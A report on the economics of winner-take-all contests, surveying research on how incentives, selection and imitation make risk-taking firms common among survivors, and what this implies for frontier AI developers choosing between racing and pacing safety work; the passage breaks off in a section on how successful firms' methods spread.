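# Why risk-takers are common among surviving firms when being first pays, and what this means for frontier AI developers

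## The claim and the terms it uses

A winner-take-all contest is one in which the best performer gets all or nearly all of the reward, however small its margin. The standard example in economics is the patent race. If two firms are developing the same drug and one files for the patent a month earlier, the other has nothing to sell after years of spending. Economists have studied for decades how such contests affect the risks firms take and which firms survive.

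The claim is that when the leader takes most of the reward, a firm that plays safe will usually finish behind some rival that gambled and got lucky. Most of the gamblers lose, and many of them disappear. But the surviving firms will tend to be those that gambled and won, so anyone who surveys the industry then will find that risk-taking is common and seems wise.

The claim matters especially for frontier AI developers (companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of the day). They choose between racing, which means developing at full speed, and pacing, which means deliberately going slower so that safety work can keep up. If competition removes the firms that pace, the developers still in front will mostly be those least inclined to pace, whatever their founders intended. It is far from certain that competition has this effect, and the answer depends on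 what "risk" and "being first" mean.

### What "riskier" means

Economists usually call one project riskier than another if its outcomes vary more but have the same average. They call an increase in variability that leaves the average unchanged a mean-preserving spread. This meaning of "riskier" is narrower than the everyday one, in which a risky project is one that will probably go badly.

Suppose a careful project pays 4 or 6 with equal chance, and a bold one pays 0 or 10 with equal chance. Both pay 5 on average. Adding a fair lottery to the end of the careful project turns it into the bold one. A firm that has landed on 4 gets 10 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.6, while a firm that has landed on 6 gets 10 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. Neither lottery changes the firm's expected payoff. In general, a project is riskier than another if its payoff is the safer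 project's payoff plus noise that averages zero whatever the safer project pays.

The definition isolates the effect of the contest. A firm that cares only about average profit has no reason to prefer either project when it keeps whatever it earns. If it prefers the bold one once there are rivals and a reward for leading, the contest is the cause. Many real gambles also lower average profit. A firm might accept one of those too if the reward for leading is large enough, but that is a stronger claim and needs its own argument.

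### Three claims folded into one

Suppose fifty firms run the careful project and fifty run the bold one, in a market where only firms that score 8 or more stay in business. All the careful firms fail, and so do about half the bold ones. The roughly twenty-five firms that remain are all risk-takers, though no firm has changed its behaviour. This rise in the share of risk-takers, caused by which firms drop out, is the *selection effect*.

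Selection doesn't always favour risk-takers. If the bar for survival is 3 instead of 8 and the projects stay the same, all fifty careful firms survive alongside the same twenty-five bold ones, so bold firms fall from half of the starting group to a third of the survivors. Which firms selection favours depends on how far above the ordinary result a firm must score to survive, and a winner-take-all contest matters because it can set that bar very high.

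The *incentive effect*, by contrast, changes which projects firms choose. Suppose the managers of the careful firms learn beforehand that the bar is 8. Their project can never reach it, so they switch to the bold one, and risk-taking rises before any results come in.

A newcomer sees that all twenty-five survivors ran the bold project and imitates them. With the bar at 8 this is the right choice, but the newcomer is likely to overestimate the odds of success, because it sees twenty-five successes out of twenty-five when the real record is twenty-five out of fifty. *Survivorship bias* is judging a strategy only by the firms that used it and survived.

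Incentives, selection and imitation can each occur without the others. If firms gamble for a reward in an industry where the losers survive comfortably as followers, there is an incentive effect but hardly any selection. If managers gamble or play safe out of habit, without considering the contest, selection still affects which of their firms survive. And firms may copy a winner's boldness even when it had nothing to do with the win.

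Counting risk-takers among the survivors therefore reveals little about why they are common. If all hundred firms had picked the bold project at the start, every survivor would be a gambler, as before, but selection would have contributed nothing. To tell the effects apart, one has to know when behaviour changed. Incentives change it before the results are in, and more so when the reward is larger. Selection changes the mix of firms only through exits, and imitation follows a conspicuous success. The remedies also differ. Shrinking the leader's reward directly weakens the incentive, whereas urging individual managers to be cautious does little against selection, because the managers who listen may be the ones whose firms disappear.

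### Going broke, betting wrong and hurting other people

"Risk" also covers several kinds of loss, and arguments about AI companies slide between them all the time.

A firm can run out of money. It can also stake its research on a method that turns out not to work. These often go together, but they don't have to. A laboratory inside a very profitable parent company can spend years on a design that fails and never come near insolvency, while a start-up can borrow enormous sums to train a model by thoroughly proven methods, taking little technical risk and a great deal of financial risk. Both are *private risks*, chances of loss that fall on the firm that takes them. (Creditors and employees lose too when a firm fails, though they at least dealt with it by choice.)

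Harm to people outside a firm may never appear in the firm's accounts. For example, a developer that releases a model without checking whether it helps criminals break into hospital networks has put strangers in danger. A *shared hazard* is a chance of disaster that one firm's conduct raises and that all firms, or everyone, must bear.

Evidence about one kind of risk is a poor guide to another, mainly because the losses affect the set of firms differently. Bankruptcy removes the firm that gambled, so the survivors are a selected group. A failed technical bet may only lower a firm's rank, and observers can still count it. A shared hazard may not remove the responsible firm any sooner than its careful rivals, and in the worst case it removes all of them together. So a finding that entrepreneurs bet their companies more readily in winner-take-all markets does not show whether they also skimp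 on safety tests. The same temperament may produce both, but that is a separate hypothesis that would need its own test.

The definition of risk also fits safety decisions poorly. Betting on an untried method can plausibly count as a mean-preserving spread, in which larger successes balance more failures. Dropping a safety test may save the firm time, but it usually raises the public's chance of harm without giving them any upside to balance it. A theorem about mean-preserving spreads therefore doesn't apply to that case without extra steps.

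### Where a leader's reward comes from

The argument holds only if being ahead pays well, so it matters why it would. A *first-mover advantage* is a lasting gain in profit or position that a firm has because it arrived before its rivals. *First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) reviews the research and traces these gains to three sources.

One source of first-mover advantage is technological leadership. The pioneer has learned to make its product cheaply by making more units than anyone else, or it has won a patent or a research race. Procter & Gamble introduced the first mass-market disposable nappy and kept its early lead partly because it held on to what it had learned about manufacturing nappies. Another source is control of scarce resources. An early firm can take the best sites, materials or other inputs before rivals know they want them, as Walmart did by opening discount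 stores in small towns. The last source is buyers' switching costs. Customers who have learned one product, or built their work around it, lose time and money by moving to a later one, so a rival must be clearly better to win them over.

Network effects belong with these. A product has them when each user gets more from it as other users join, as with a telephone system or a marketplace. They can turn a small early lead into a very large one, but the advantage goes to the firm that becomes big first, which may not be the firm that entered first.

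Montgomery and Lieberman list four advantages that followers have. They can benefit from what the pioneer spent on, for instance, research or teaching customers what the product is for. They can wait until it is clear which technology works and what buyers want. A major change in technology can give them a new way into the market. And the incumbent may be slow to adapt, because it has invested in the old way of doing things and doesn't want to undercut its own products. Book Stacks Unlimited was selling books online in 1992, three years before Amazon's site opened, but few people now remember it.

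A firm's decision depends on how much more it would gain by leading than by following, a difference this report calls the *prize*. A hugely profitable market can still offer a small prize if the firm in second place does nearly as well. A market can also hold a winner-take-all contest every year without any first-mover advantage, if last year's winner starts level with everyone else. For frontier AI, the prize depends heavily on how long a lead lasts, which has to be established from evidence rather than inferred from the word "race".

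The older evidence that pioneers prosper has survivorship bias. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip*, Lieberman and Montgomery surveyed the field and found that samples of "pioneering" companies were full of followers that had entered after the real leader failed. Researchers had also largely ignored the chance that pioneering could bankrupt a company. When failed pioneers are missing from the data, being early looks safer and more profitable than it was.

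In a 1998 retrospective, *First-Mover (Dis)Advantages*, Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery recalled that their original paper on first-mover advantage grew out of lunchtime disagreements in the summer of 1986, when they discovered that they understood the term very differently.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea that luck can fill an industry with risk-takers is much older than the AI companies. The economist Armen Alchian gave its classic statement in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), which begins by criticising the textbook assumption that firms maximise profit. Alchian pointed out that under uncertainty, every action has a range of possible results. If one action has a higher average profit but a wider spread than another, it makes no sense to ask which is "the maximum", so firms can't choose between them by maximising profit.

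Firms survive if they make a profit and disappear if they make a loss, whether the profit came from foresight or accident. A firm only has to be better than its actual competitors, not good in any absolute sense. Alchian concluded from this that the more uncertain the world, the greater the possibility that profits go to the "venturesome and lucky rather than to logical, careful, fact-gathering individuals".

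Alchian imagines travellers leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still driving, and onlookers may call them wise. If someone moves the petrol to another road, a different set of drivers keeps going, so the pattern of traffic changes although no driver has changed course. This is the selection effect, and Alchian said the same of firms. An economist can predict that the characteristics of the surviving set will change without predicting that any single firm will change.

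Alchian also anticipated the objection that long success must reflect skill. Borrowing from the mathematician Émile Borel, he imagined two million Parisians paired off to toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, each pair stopping when the two players were level again. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and after a thousand years about a dozen. (The chance that a pair is still playing after *n* tosses is roughly √(2/(π*n*)), which gives about 78 pairs and 8, so Alchian's figures are a little high. The number falls slowly because playing a hundred times as long still leaves a tenth as many pairs.) He concluded that nobody can infer skill from a company's surviving for a century without knowing how many companies started out, and how large, risky and frequent their commitments were. Any explanation of why today's leading AI developers are ahead needs the same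 information.

Alchian also wrote that managers who can't calculate the best action copy whatever the visible successes have in common. Copying spares them the blame for a bad decision of their own. Those who depart from the rules and succeed are called innovators, while those who fail are called "reckless violators of tried-and-true rules". Alchian added that people copy badly, and that a bad copy is sometimes a useful invention.

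Alchian used the world of pure chance to explain his argument and did not deny that firms plan. He proved nothing about risk-takers in particular, and the firms in his argument needed only to make a profit to survive, not to come first.

Later work on research races added a reward for being first. In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) studied firms that care only about average profit, in a market that rewards only the winner and gives it the entire social benefit of the discovery. They showed that such a market produces a wider spread in the quality of discoveries than would be best for society. Jean Tirole's 1988 textbook on industrial economics taught many students that firms in a patent race will lean towards riskier research because the race resembles a winner-take-all game.

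Both of those statements are about what firms choose. It is easy to move from a claim about choice to one about survival without noticing. *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games* (Dekel and Scotchmer, 1999) describes a "long-standing conjecture" about survival, that winner-take-all games lead to the survival of risk-takers and the extinction of the cautious. Dekel and Scotchmer tested this conjecture and found that the outcome is subtler than it suggests.

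## Why a prize for the leader makes risk worth taking

When a firm keeps whatever it earns, a terrible result leaves it worse off than a mediocre one. In a winner-take-all contest, the runner-up gets nothing, just like a firm whose project fails completely. A firm therefore loses nothing by choosing a riskier project that makes terrible results more likely and mediocre ones less likely, and if the project also makes excellent results more likely, the firm comes out ahead. Managers who want the best chance of winning have reason to choose such a project even if they have no taste for danger.

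Ostler (2013), in *Essays on Strategic Risk Taking Under Competition*, gives the example of a contest with a hundred competitors, where only an extremely good result can win. A firm that picks the dependable project in such a contest is certain to lose. Ostler thinks the market for cancer drugs comes close to this. Scores of candidates fail for every drug that doctors prescribe, and a drug that works slightly better than the next best takes almost all of its market.

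### A leader and a laggard

Suppose two firms are developing the same product, and buyers will take only the better version. The leader's quality is *d* units higher on average. Each firm's final quality follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) around its own average. The standard deviation, which measures how widely results spread, is σ₁ for the leader and σ₂ for the laggard.

The laggard wins if its quality minus the leader's is above zero. If the two results are independent, this difference also follows a normal distribution. Its average is −*d*, and its standard deviation is √(σ₁² + σ₂²), because the variances of independent quantities add up. The laggard's chance of winning is therefore

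Φ(−*d* / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a normal variable with average 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below *z*.

With *d* = 1 and both spreads at 0.5, the laggard wins about 8% of the time. If it switches to a project with a spread of 2, its chance rises to about 31%, although its average quality hasn't improved.

| Leader's spread | Laggard's spread | Laggard's chance of winning |
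|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 31% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 31% |
| 2 | 2 | 36% |

Extra variability helps the laggard whichever firm it comes from, so the leader wants as little of it as possible. But the leader can't do much about a laggard that gambles. If the laggard's spread is 2, it wins 31% of the time even if the leader removes all the uncertainty from its own project. The laggard's chance of winning never reaches one half, however wide the spreads become.

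The laggard would gamble even if doing so lowered its average quality. With a spread of 2, its project could be 1.9 units worse on average, almost twice the initial gap, before its chance of winning fell back to 8%. A contest can therefore lead a firm to choose a project that is both riskier and worse on average, provided that the firm is no worse off for finishing further behind.

### Level firms

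When *d* is zero, the formula gives Φ(0), which is one half whatever the spreads are, so two level firms can't improve their odds by taking more risk. A wider spread increases a firm's chances of a big win and a big defeat equally, and the size of a win doesn't matter here.

With more than two firms, the winner has to beat the best of its rivals, and the best of several results is usually well above average. Ostler considers four firms whose projects all deliver exactly the average result, so they tie and each wins with probability 1/4. If one takes a gamble with symmetrical outcomes instead, it finishes first half the time and last the other half, so its chance of winning doubles to 1/2. With *n* firms, the chance rises from 1/*n* to 1/2.

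The jump is smaller when the rivals' results vary too. Suppose all four firms have a spread of 0.5 and one raises its spread to 2. Its chances of winning and of coming last each rise from 25% to about 42%, while its chance of finishing second or third falls from 50% to 16%.

The other three firms have the same reason to gamble. Once all four have a spread of 2, each wins 25% of the time again, so none has gained. But a firm that went back to the safe project on its own would win only about 14% of the time. Buyers do gain, because the best of the four results rises from about 0.5 units above the average to about 2.1.

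Ostler proved that when identical firms face symmetrical risks, each does best to take as much risk as it can if fewer than half of them can win, and as little as possible if more than half can. If exactly half can win, the amount of risk makes no difference. For example, if four firms compete in a market with room for three, each survives with probability 3/4 when all play safe, but a firm that gambles alone cuts its chance to 1/2.

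The rule changes when risks are lopsided, as they often are in research, where a few projects succeed enormously and most disappoint. Suppose three firms can each get the average result for certain, which gives each a one-third chance of winning. If one firm takes a small gamble instead, it beats the average almost half the time, so its chance of winning rises from one-third to almost half. In one of Ostler's examples of a highly skewed project, however, 84% of attempts fall short of the average, so a firm that chose it against two safe rivals would win only 16% of the time. With risks like these, firms settle on a moderate gamble when there are few winners, and they take more risk as the number of entrants grows.

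### Entrepreneurs who only look like gamblers

Someone who saw only these firms' choices and failures might conclude that their owners enjoy risk. Researchers have often described entrepreneurs as people who mind risk less than others do. Ostler argues that this apparent taste for risk may be a result of competition rather than the cause of risky choices. In the model, competition makes risk-neutral entrepreneurs, who care only about average profit, appear to seek risk.

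Ostler separates the decision to enter a contest from the decision about how to compete in it. An owner who puts savings into a start-up takes a financial risk, which a nervous person may reasonably decline. Once the firm is competing, its managers choose how variable its performance will be compared with its rivals', which Ostler calls strategic risk. If the firm can only win or lose, nervous and bold owners should choose the same project, the one with the best chance of winning. The boldness of a firm's projects is therefore weak evidence of its founders' temperaments.

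Ostler tested the theory on American liver-transplant centres. Before a reform in 2002, a centre could move a patient up the waiting list by putting the patient in intensive care, and some centres broke the rules to do so, risking punishment. New centres used intensive care more than established ones did, and their use fell further after the reform. Centres also took more of this risk where they faced more competition. These results fit the theory but aren't a clean test of it, because a centre that cheated raised its average number of transplants as well as its risk of punishment.

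### Whether patent races make research too risky

Economists who study patent races have mostly asked whether competing firms take more risk than is best for society. The answer isn't obvious, because society also benefits from bold research. If several firms look for a better way to make something, people will use only the best method any of them finds, so the failures do little harm and the occasional great success is worth a lot.

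Dasgupta and Maskin showed how firms can take too much risk. In their example, one firm has a project whose quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 4 and 5. A second firm can choose the same kind of project or one that ranges from 3 to 6 with the same average. Each firm wins half the time in either case. But the winner collects the full value of its discovery, so the second firm earns more when it wins with the wider project.

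By choosing the wider project, the second firm raises its expected reward from 2.33 to 2.61, a gain of 0.28. Society gets the better of the two discoveries, whose expected value rises from 4.67 to 4.89, a gain of only 0.22. The difference of 0.06 is the first firm's loss, because a result close to 5 no longer makes it almost certain to win. So if the wider project cost 0.25 more to run, the second firm would choose it, although society would be better off if it didn't.

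Dasgupta and Maskin proved that firms take too much risk in this way if very good results aren't too rare. Their condition is that *x* times *f*(*x*) increases with *x*, where *f*(*x*) is the probability density of a result of quality *x*. A uniform distribution satisfies this condition, but the far upper tail of a bell curve doesn't. The condition isn't necessary, so firms may still take too much risk when it fails.

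Other models give different answers. *Is the Market Biased Against Risky R&D?* (Klette and de Meza, 1986) models a patent race in which the invention's arrival date is uncertain. In this model, if the possible arrival dates are distributed symmetrically, competing firms never take less risk than is best for society, and may take more. This result contradicted a 1980 paper by Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986) found in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development* that the gap between what firms choose and what is best for society depends on how lopsided the possible results are, so Klette and de Meza's assumption of symmetry matters.

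Cabral (1994), in *Bias in Market Research-and-Development Portfolios*, reached the opposite conclusion, that competing firms take too little risk. Färnstrand Damsgaard, Norbäck and colleagues (2017) similarly argue in *Why Entrepreneurs Choose Risky R&D Projects* that entrepreneurs choose risky projects, but not risky enough ones. The answer can depend on how much of a discovery's value the winner is assumed to keep. Dasgupta and Maskin assume the winner keeps all of it. An inventor who could keep the full value of a modest improvement, but only a small part of the value of a great breakthrough, would have less reason to gamble than would be best for society.

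The incentive effect is compatible with both sides of this dispute. A contest can make a firm take more risk than it would without rivals, and the firm may still take "too little risk" in the sense of less than an imaginary planner would choose for everyone's benefit.

### Copying a rival's method

Firms also choose whether to bet on the same method as their rivals. Suppose method A works with probability 50% and method B with probability 30%, and a method that works will work for every firm that tries it. Two firms compete for a reward of 100, which they split if both succeed. If both use A, each can expect 25. A firm that switched to B could expect only 22.5, so both stay with A. If one did switch, the chance that at least one of them succeeds would rise from 50% to 65%, but most of the benefit would go to the other firm, which would win outright more often.

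Dasgupta and Maskin found that this tendency is general in their model, and that competing firms choose projects that are too similar. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee found that neither firms nor society has a preference about similarity in itself. The results are compatible if similarity becomes a problem only when a different method costs more or works less often, as B does here. Also, if every firm relies on method A and it fails, they all fail together and no firm's rank changes.

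The preference for similarity changes when one firm is ahead. In *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, Cabral (2000) describes two laboratories that are looking for a better superconductor and must choose which ceramic to work on. If they choose the same ceramic, both advance or neither does, so the leader keeps its lead. The leader therefore wants to copy the laggard, while the laggard wants to work on something else.

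If one ceramic is slightly more promising, the leader chooses it more often than the laggard does. The laggard gives up some chance of progress for a chance to close the gap, so the gap tends to grow. When one ceramic is much better, both laboratories work on it. Cabral compared this to a two-boat sailing race, where the leading boat protects its lead by matching the other's moves. Races between many boats are more complicated, and Cabral suspected the same of research races between many firms.

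### Gambling from behind

In a race with many rounds, a firm has to consider how today's result will affect its later position. A firm far ahead already earns about as much as it ever will, so extending its lead would gain it little, while losing the lead would cost it a lot. A firm far behind has little to lose by falling further back and a lot to gain by catching up. *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance* (Cabral 2003) gives conditions under which the leader therefore picks the safe technology and the laggard picks the risky one.

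Cabral and Anderson, in *Dynamic Competition with Choice of Variance*, found the same pattern among patient players, who give a lot of weight to future rewards. They also gave a condition under which both players take risks while the race is close, so that one of them soon becomes dominant. A race with a clear leader may then contain one cautious firm and one gambler, while a close race may contain only gamblers. (Researchers have tested the prediction about laggards in laboratories, with mixed results.)

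In Cabral and Anderson's model, neither player can quit, and gambling doesn't change a player's average progress. *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) drops both restrictions. Two firms pay a running cost for as long as they stay in a race. The firm in front may win at any moment, while the firm behind must overtake before it can win. Each can advance at a steady pace or make a risky move, which may send it forwards or backwards and whose average pace may differ from the steady one.

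Liu found that the follower always makes the risky move, however low the move's average return, until the gap grows so large that the follower quits. It stays in the race longer if the reward is large compared with the running cost. If no risky move were available, it would quit as soon as it fell slightly behind.

The leader never takes the risky move if it is no faster on average than steady progress, and always takes it if it is much faster. If it is only somewhat faster, the leader plays safe until the follower is close to quitting, and then gambles to push the follower out. By then the lead is so large that a bad result is unlikely to let the follower catch up. A leader that suddenly takes risks may therefore be trying to end the race.

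### Gambling in place of effort

Firms also decide how hard to work, and risk can replace effort. Hans Hvide's *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking* (2002) shows that workers competing for a reward such as a promotion may take a lot of risk and do little work when they can choose their level of risk as well as their effort.

When two evenly matched firms have normally distributed quality with a standard deviation of 0.5, one that works harder and raises its average by 0.1 increases its chance of winning by about 5.6 percentage points. If both standard deviations are 2, the same work adds only 1.4 points. Luck then almost entirely decides who wins, so neither firm has much reason to work hard. If neither does, each still wins half the time and both avoid the extra effort.

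*Risk Taking and Effort Provision in Tournaments* (2025) applies the same reasoning to overconfident contestants. Contestants who believe they are much better than their opponent see themselves as leaders, so they take fewer risks than rational contestants do, even though people often expect overconfidence to make someone reckless. Taking fewer risks makes the outcome depend less on luck, so they may also work harder.

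A larger reward for the winner doesn't always lead contestants to gamble instead of working. In Whitmeyer's *Distributional Competition* (2026), each contestant can choose any range of possible results, at a cost. For a broad class of costs, more unequal rewards make results both better on average and riskier. The effect of larger rewards may depend largely on what risk costs. Contestants who can add variability for free can use it to avoid work, but in Whitmeyer's model they incur a cost for every improvement in their chance of an excellent result.

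### When the incentive fails

When one of the four level firms raised its spread from 0.5 to 2, its chances of coming first and of coming last each rose by 17 percentage points, and its chance of finishing in the middle fell accordingly. The risk is therefore worth taking only if a firm would gain more by finishing first instead of in the middle than it would lose by finishing last instead of in the middle.

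| Reward for first | Reward for second and third | Reward for last | Expected reward if all play safe | Expected reward for a lone gambler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 42 |
| 100 | 40 | 0 | 45 | 48 |
| 100 | 70 | 0 | 60 | 53 |
| 100 | 40 | −60 | 30 | 23 |

Gambling is still slightly better than playing safe if followers earn 40, but worse if they earn 70, even though the leader's reward is the same. *Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests* (2021) has a similar result for players who decide when to stop gambling. They gamble longest when the winner takes everything and shortest when everyone gets the same reward.

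The last row shows the effect of a bankruptcy that costs the firm 60. Followers earn only 40, as in the second row, but a firm that comes last now loses so much that gambling no longer pays. This holds only if the firm bears the loss itself. Limited liability weakens the deterrent by capping what owners can lose.

A firm that is well ahead also has little reason to gamble. In the two-firm example, the leader wins 92% of the time when both spreads are 0.5, and raising its own spread to 2 would cut this to 69%. But caution isn't always safe for a leader with many rivals. Ostler found that if newcomers can take very large risks and few firms can win, established firms will take risks too, because their head start no longer protects them.

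The incentive also disappears if firms know that arriving late is an advantage. Dasgupta and Maskin point out that each firm would then wait for another to move first, making the contest a war of attrition rather than a race.

When a gamble lowers a firm's average result, some firms in an industry may still take it while others don't. *Taking a Chance* (Ross, 2012) studies firms that sell to the same customers. The firm with the best product earns only the difference between its product's value and that of the next best. If two identical firms both play safe, they compete their prices down to cost and earn nothing. If one gambles, each will sometimes have the better product, so both can expect a profit. Ross found that one firm gambles heavily and the other takes no risk.

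In the simplest version, the gambler's product is equally likely to end up 0.25 better than its rival's or 0.75 worse. The gambler can therefore expect to earn 0.125, which is better than nothing but only a third of the cautious firm's 0.375. With enough competitors, the boldest firm can earn more than the one that takes no risk. Firms with entirely separate groups of customers don't gamble, because they have no rival to beat.

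Ross also considered gambles that usually pay a little and occasionally end in disaster, such as cutting corners on product safety. In this second model, every project has the same average result and the same amount of risk, and firms choose only whether the rare extreme result is very good or very bad. Exactly one firm chooses a small chance of disaster, while all the others choose a small chance of great success. If there are more than two firms, the one that risks disaster earns the most on average. The disaster is damage to the firm's own reputation and sales, and the model does not count harm to customers.

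## How selection and imitation raise the share of risk-takers

A prize for the leader can tempt managers only if they can choose their projects. Dekel and Scotchmer removed that choice from their model to isolate the effect of selection. Each player runs one project for life, so risk-taking can spread only if risk-takers leave more successors than cautious players do.

The model draws on biology as much as economics. In some species, a few males father almost all the young. In one sample of elephant seals, fewer than one male in ten ever bred. Dekel and Scotchmer asked whether males in such species would evolve to take risks. The same mathematics applies to firms if some market process spreads the behavior of successful firms as reproduction spreads the traits of successful males.

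### Firms that can't change their project

A very large population of firms splits at random into groups of *m*. Each firm's project produces a random result, and the firm with the best result in each group wins. The winner has *m* offspring, all with the same project as their parent, and the losers have none. The offspring then form new groups and the contest starts again.

If three firms in a group of ten run project A, and A gives them no advantage, one of the three will win 30% of the time. Dekel and Scotchmer call a project *favored* if the firms running it win a larger share of contests than their share of the group, whatever mix of projects the group contains. A favored project always takes over the population because its share of the winners in each round is larger than its share of the contestants.

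A project is always favored if it gives a firm at least as good a chance of beating any given score and a better chance of beating some, but a riskier project may not be. In one of Dekel and Scotchmer's examples, a safe project always pays 1, while a risky one pays 2.5 with probability 1/3 and 0.25 with probability 2/3. Both pay 1 on average. In a contest between one firm of each kind, the safe firm wins two times out of three, so risky firms become rarer in each generation until hardly any are left. The size of the large payoff doesn't help them, because 1.01 would beat the safe firm just as well as 2.5 does.

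A different gamble takes over under the same conditions. It pays 1.5 with probability 2/3 and nothing otherwise, so it also averages 1, but it beats the safe project two times out of three. Contests between two firms favour whichever project usually pays more, which may or may not be the risky one. The three projects form a circle: the gamble that often pays 1.5 tends to beat the safe project, which tends to beat the gamble that occasionally pays 2.5, which beats the gamble that often pays 1.5 five times out of nine.

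### From two contestants to ten

Dekel and Scotchmer worked through this example only for contests between two competitors. Their rule for how the population changes also gives the outcome for larger groups, but the figures below come from a direct calculation, not their paper.

Take the safe project that pays 1 and the risky one that pays 2.5 a third of the time, and let *r* be the share of firms that are risky. A firm picked at random gets 2.5 with probability *r*/3. A risky firm wins the contest if anyone in the group gets 2.5, or if the whole group is risky and everyone gets 0.25. The share of risky firms in the next generation is therefore

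1 − (1 − *r*/3)^*m* + (2*r*/3)^*m*.

With *m* = 2 this simplifies to *r*(2 + *r*)/3, which is smaller than *r* as long as any safe firms remain.

| Firms in each contest | Equal share of wins | Chance that a lone risky firm wins | Chance that a lone safe firm wins | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 33% | 67% | Safe firms take over |
| 3 | 33% | 33% | 44% | Safe firms take over |
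| 4 | 25% | 33% | 30% | About 72% of firms are risky |
| 5 | 20% | 33% | 19.8% | Risky firms take over |
| 10 | 10% | 33% | 3% | Risky firms take over |

A lone risky firm wins whenever it gets 2.5, so its chance of winning is 1/3 no matter how many safe rivals it has. A lone safe firm wins only if all its risky rivals get 0.25, which becomes less likely with each added rival.

With four firms in each contest, neither the safe nor the risky project takes over. When risk-takers are scarce, a risky firm does well because no other firm in its group is likely to get 2.5. When they are common, they mostly compete with one another for wins, and all the risky firms in a group fail often enough for safe firms to persist. The population settles where both kinds of firm win a quarter of their contests. This happens when 5*r*² + 9*r* − 9 = 0, where *r* is the share of risky firms, so about 72% of firms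 are risky.

The speed of the change also depends on how many firms compete in each contest. If half the firms are risky at the start, ten rounds of two-firm contests reduce their share to about 2%, while ten rounds of three-firm contests reduce it to 23%. In ten-firm contests, the risky share reaches 97% after two rounds. Risky firms eventually take over in five-firm contests too, but their advantage near the end is so small that the share of safe firms takes about 56 rounds to halve.

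The results would be the same if managers could choose their projects, because selection and managers' incentives both depend only on a project's chance of winning. For example, if four managers competed for a single reward and each picked the risky project with probability 72%, none would have a reason to change.

### Why crowded contests favour the upper tail

For any contest size, some gambles succeed too rarely to outcompete the safe project. But the same gamble can outcompete it in a larger contest. Dekel and Scotchmer's general result uses a condition they call *tail dominance*. One project tail dominates another if, for some threshold, it has a strictly better chance of beating that threshold and at least as good a chance of beating every higher score. How the projects perform below the threshold doesn't matter.

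A project that is riskier in the sense of a mean-preserving spread always tail dominates the safer project. Dekel and Scotchmer proved that in large enough groups, a project that tail dominates all the others takes over, because the best of many results almost always comes from the top of the range.

Tail dominance does not depend on average payoffs. If the risky project in the table paid nothing when it failed, instead of 0.25, its average payoff would fall from 1 to 0.83, but every number in the table would stay the same because a failed firm loses to a safe one either way. Similarly, when the payoffs of two projects follow bell curves, the project with the wider spread tail-dominates the other, however much lower its average is.

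Suppose, as an extreme case, that a project pays 2.5 once in a hundred attempts and otherwise pays nothing, so its average payoff is a fortieth of the safe project's. By the same direct calculation, this project dies out if a hundred firms or fewer take part in each contest, but takes over completely once there are about 650. Nearly every firm in that population earns nothing, while each winner earns two and a half times what a safe firm could have earned.

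### When the whole industry is one contest

Most industries don't consist of thousands of separate contests, so Dekel and Scotchmer built a second model. In it, the entire population competes at once, and a single winner passes its project to everyone in the next generation. Each offspring has a small chance of mutating and running the other project instead, much as a founder might ignore the fashion in a market. At almost any moment nearly all firms run the same project, and the industry switches when a mutant wins. A project succeeds in this model if the industry spends most of its time running it.

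Dekel and Scotchmer found, to their surprise, that a single huge contest supports the conjecture less well than many small ones do. In their example, project F pays 1 or 2 with equal chance, and project G pays 0 or 2 with equal chance, so F is plainly better and tail dominates G. F takes over in many small contests because sometimes nobody in a group gets 2 (one time in sixteen with four firms), and then a firm with F beats any firm with G. In a single contest between a hundred firms, somebody almost certainly gets 2. The winner is then picked at random from the firms that did, and F and G firms are equally likely to be among them. The industry therefore switches back and forth, spending about half its time on each project.

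When everyone competes in one large contest, an industry can run the worse project half the time simply because that project's best possible result is as good as the better project's. To rule this out, Dekel and Scotchmer needed a stronger condition, that F can produce results higher than any G can produce. Under that condition, if the population is large and mutations are rare, the industry spends nearly all its time on F. In an industry full of F firms, at least one will almost certainly score above G's maximum, so a single G firm has hardly any chance of winning. In an industry full of G firms, a single F firm wins whenever it scores above that maximum.

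The gamble that pays 2.5 meets this condition against a safe project that always pays 1. If one of twenty risky firms switched to the safe project, it would win about one contest in 2,200. A single risky firm among nineteen safe ones would win one in three.

With only a few firms the imbalance is much smaller. If mutations are so rare that no more than one appears at a time, an industry of *n* firms spends a fraction

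(1/3) / (1/3 + (2/3)^(*n*−1))

of its time on the risky project. That comes to 33% with two firms, 53% with four and 93% with ten. (These figures are again a direct calculation from the model.) A duopoly would spend most of its time playing safe, even though the winner takes everything and the gamble's best result is far out of the safe firm's reach.

In a concentrated industry, selection can therefore favour gamblers when there are ten serious contenders but not when there are three. The count should include every firm that could have won when it placed its bet, so if thirty start-ups competed and three remain, the number is thirty. Counting only today's few leading AI developers could make selection for risk look weaker than it was.

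*Risk aversion as an evolutionary adaptation* (2013) also found that group size matters, using a different evolutionary model. Agents that competed in small groups evolved a preference for strategies whose payoffs varied little, while those in large groups evolved no preference either way. Total population size and migration between groups made no difference.

Cautious players may also survive by staying out of the contest. Wärneryd (1995), in *Rent, Risk and Replication*, modelled a contest in which risk-lovers come to specialise in competing for the reward, while players with other attitudes to risk may survive alongside them. Together, the contestants spend the full value of the reward competing for it, so risk-lovers gain no lasting advantage over the rest. Someone who looked only at the contestants would see risk-lovers and might wrongly conclude that cautious players had died out.

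### What takes the place of offspring

A successful firm's methods can spread to other firms in three ways. Its employees leave to found companies, which they run the way they learned to run the first one. Investors look for start-ups that resemble their last big success, and managers at other firms copy the successful firm's habits.

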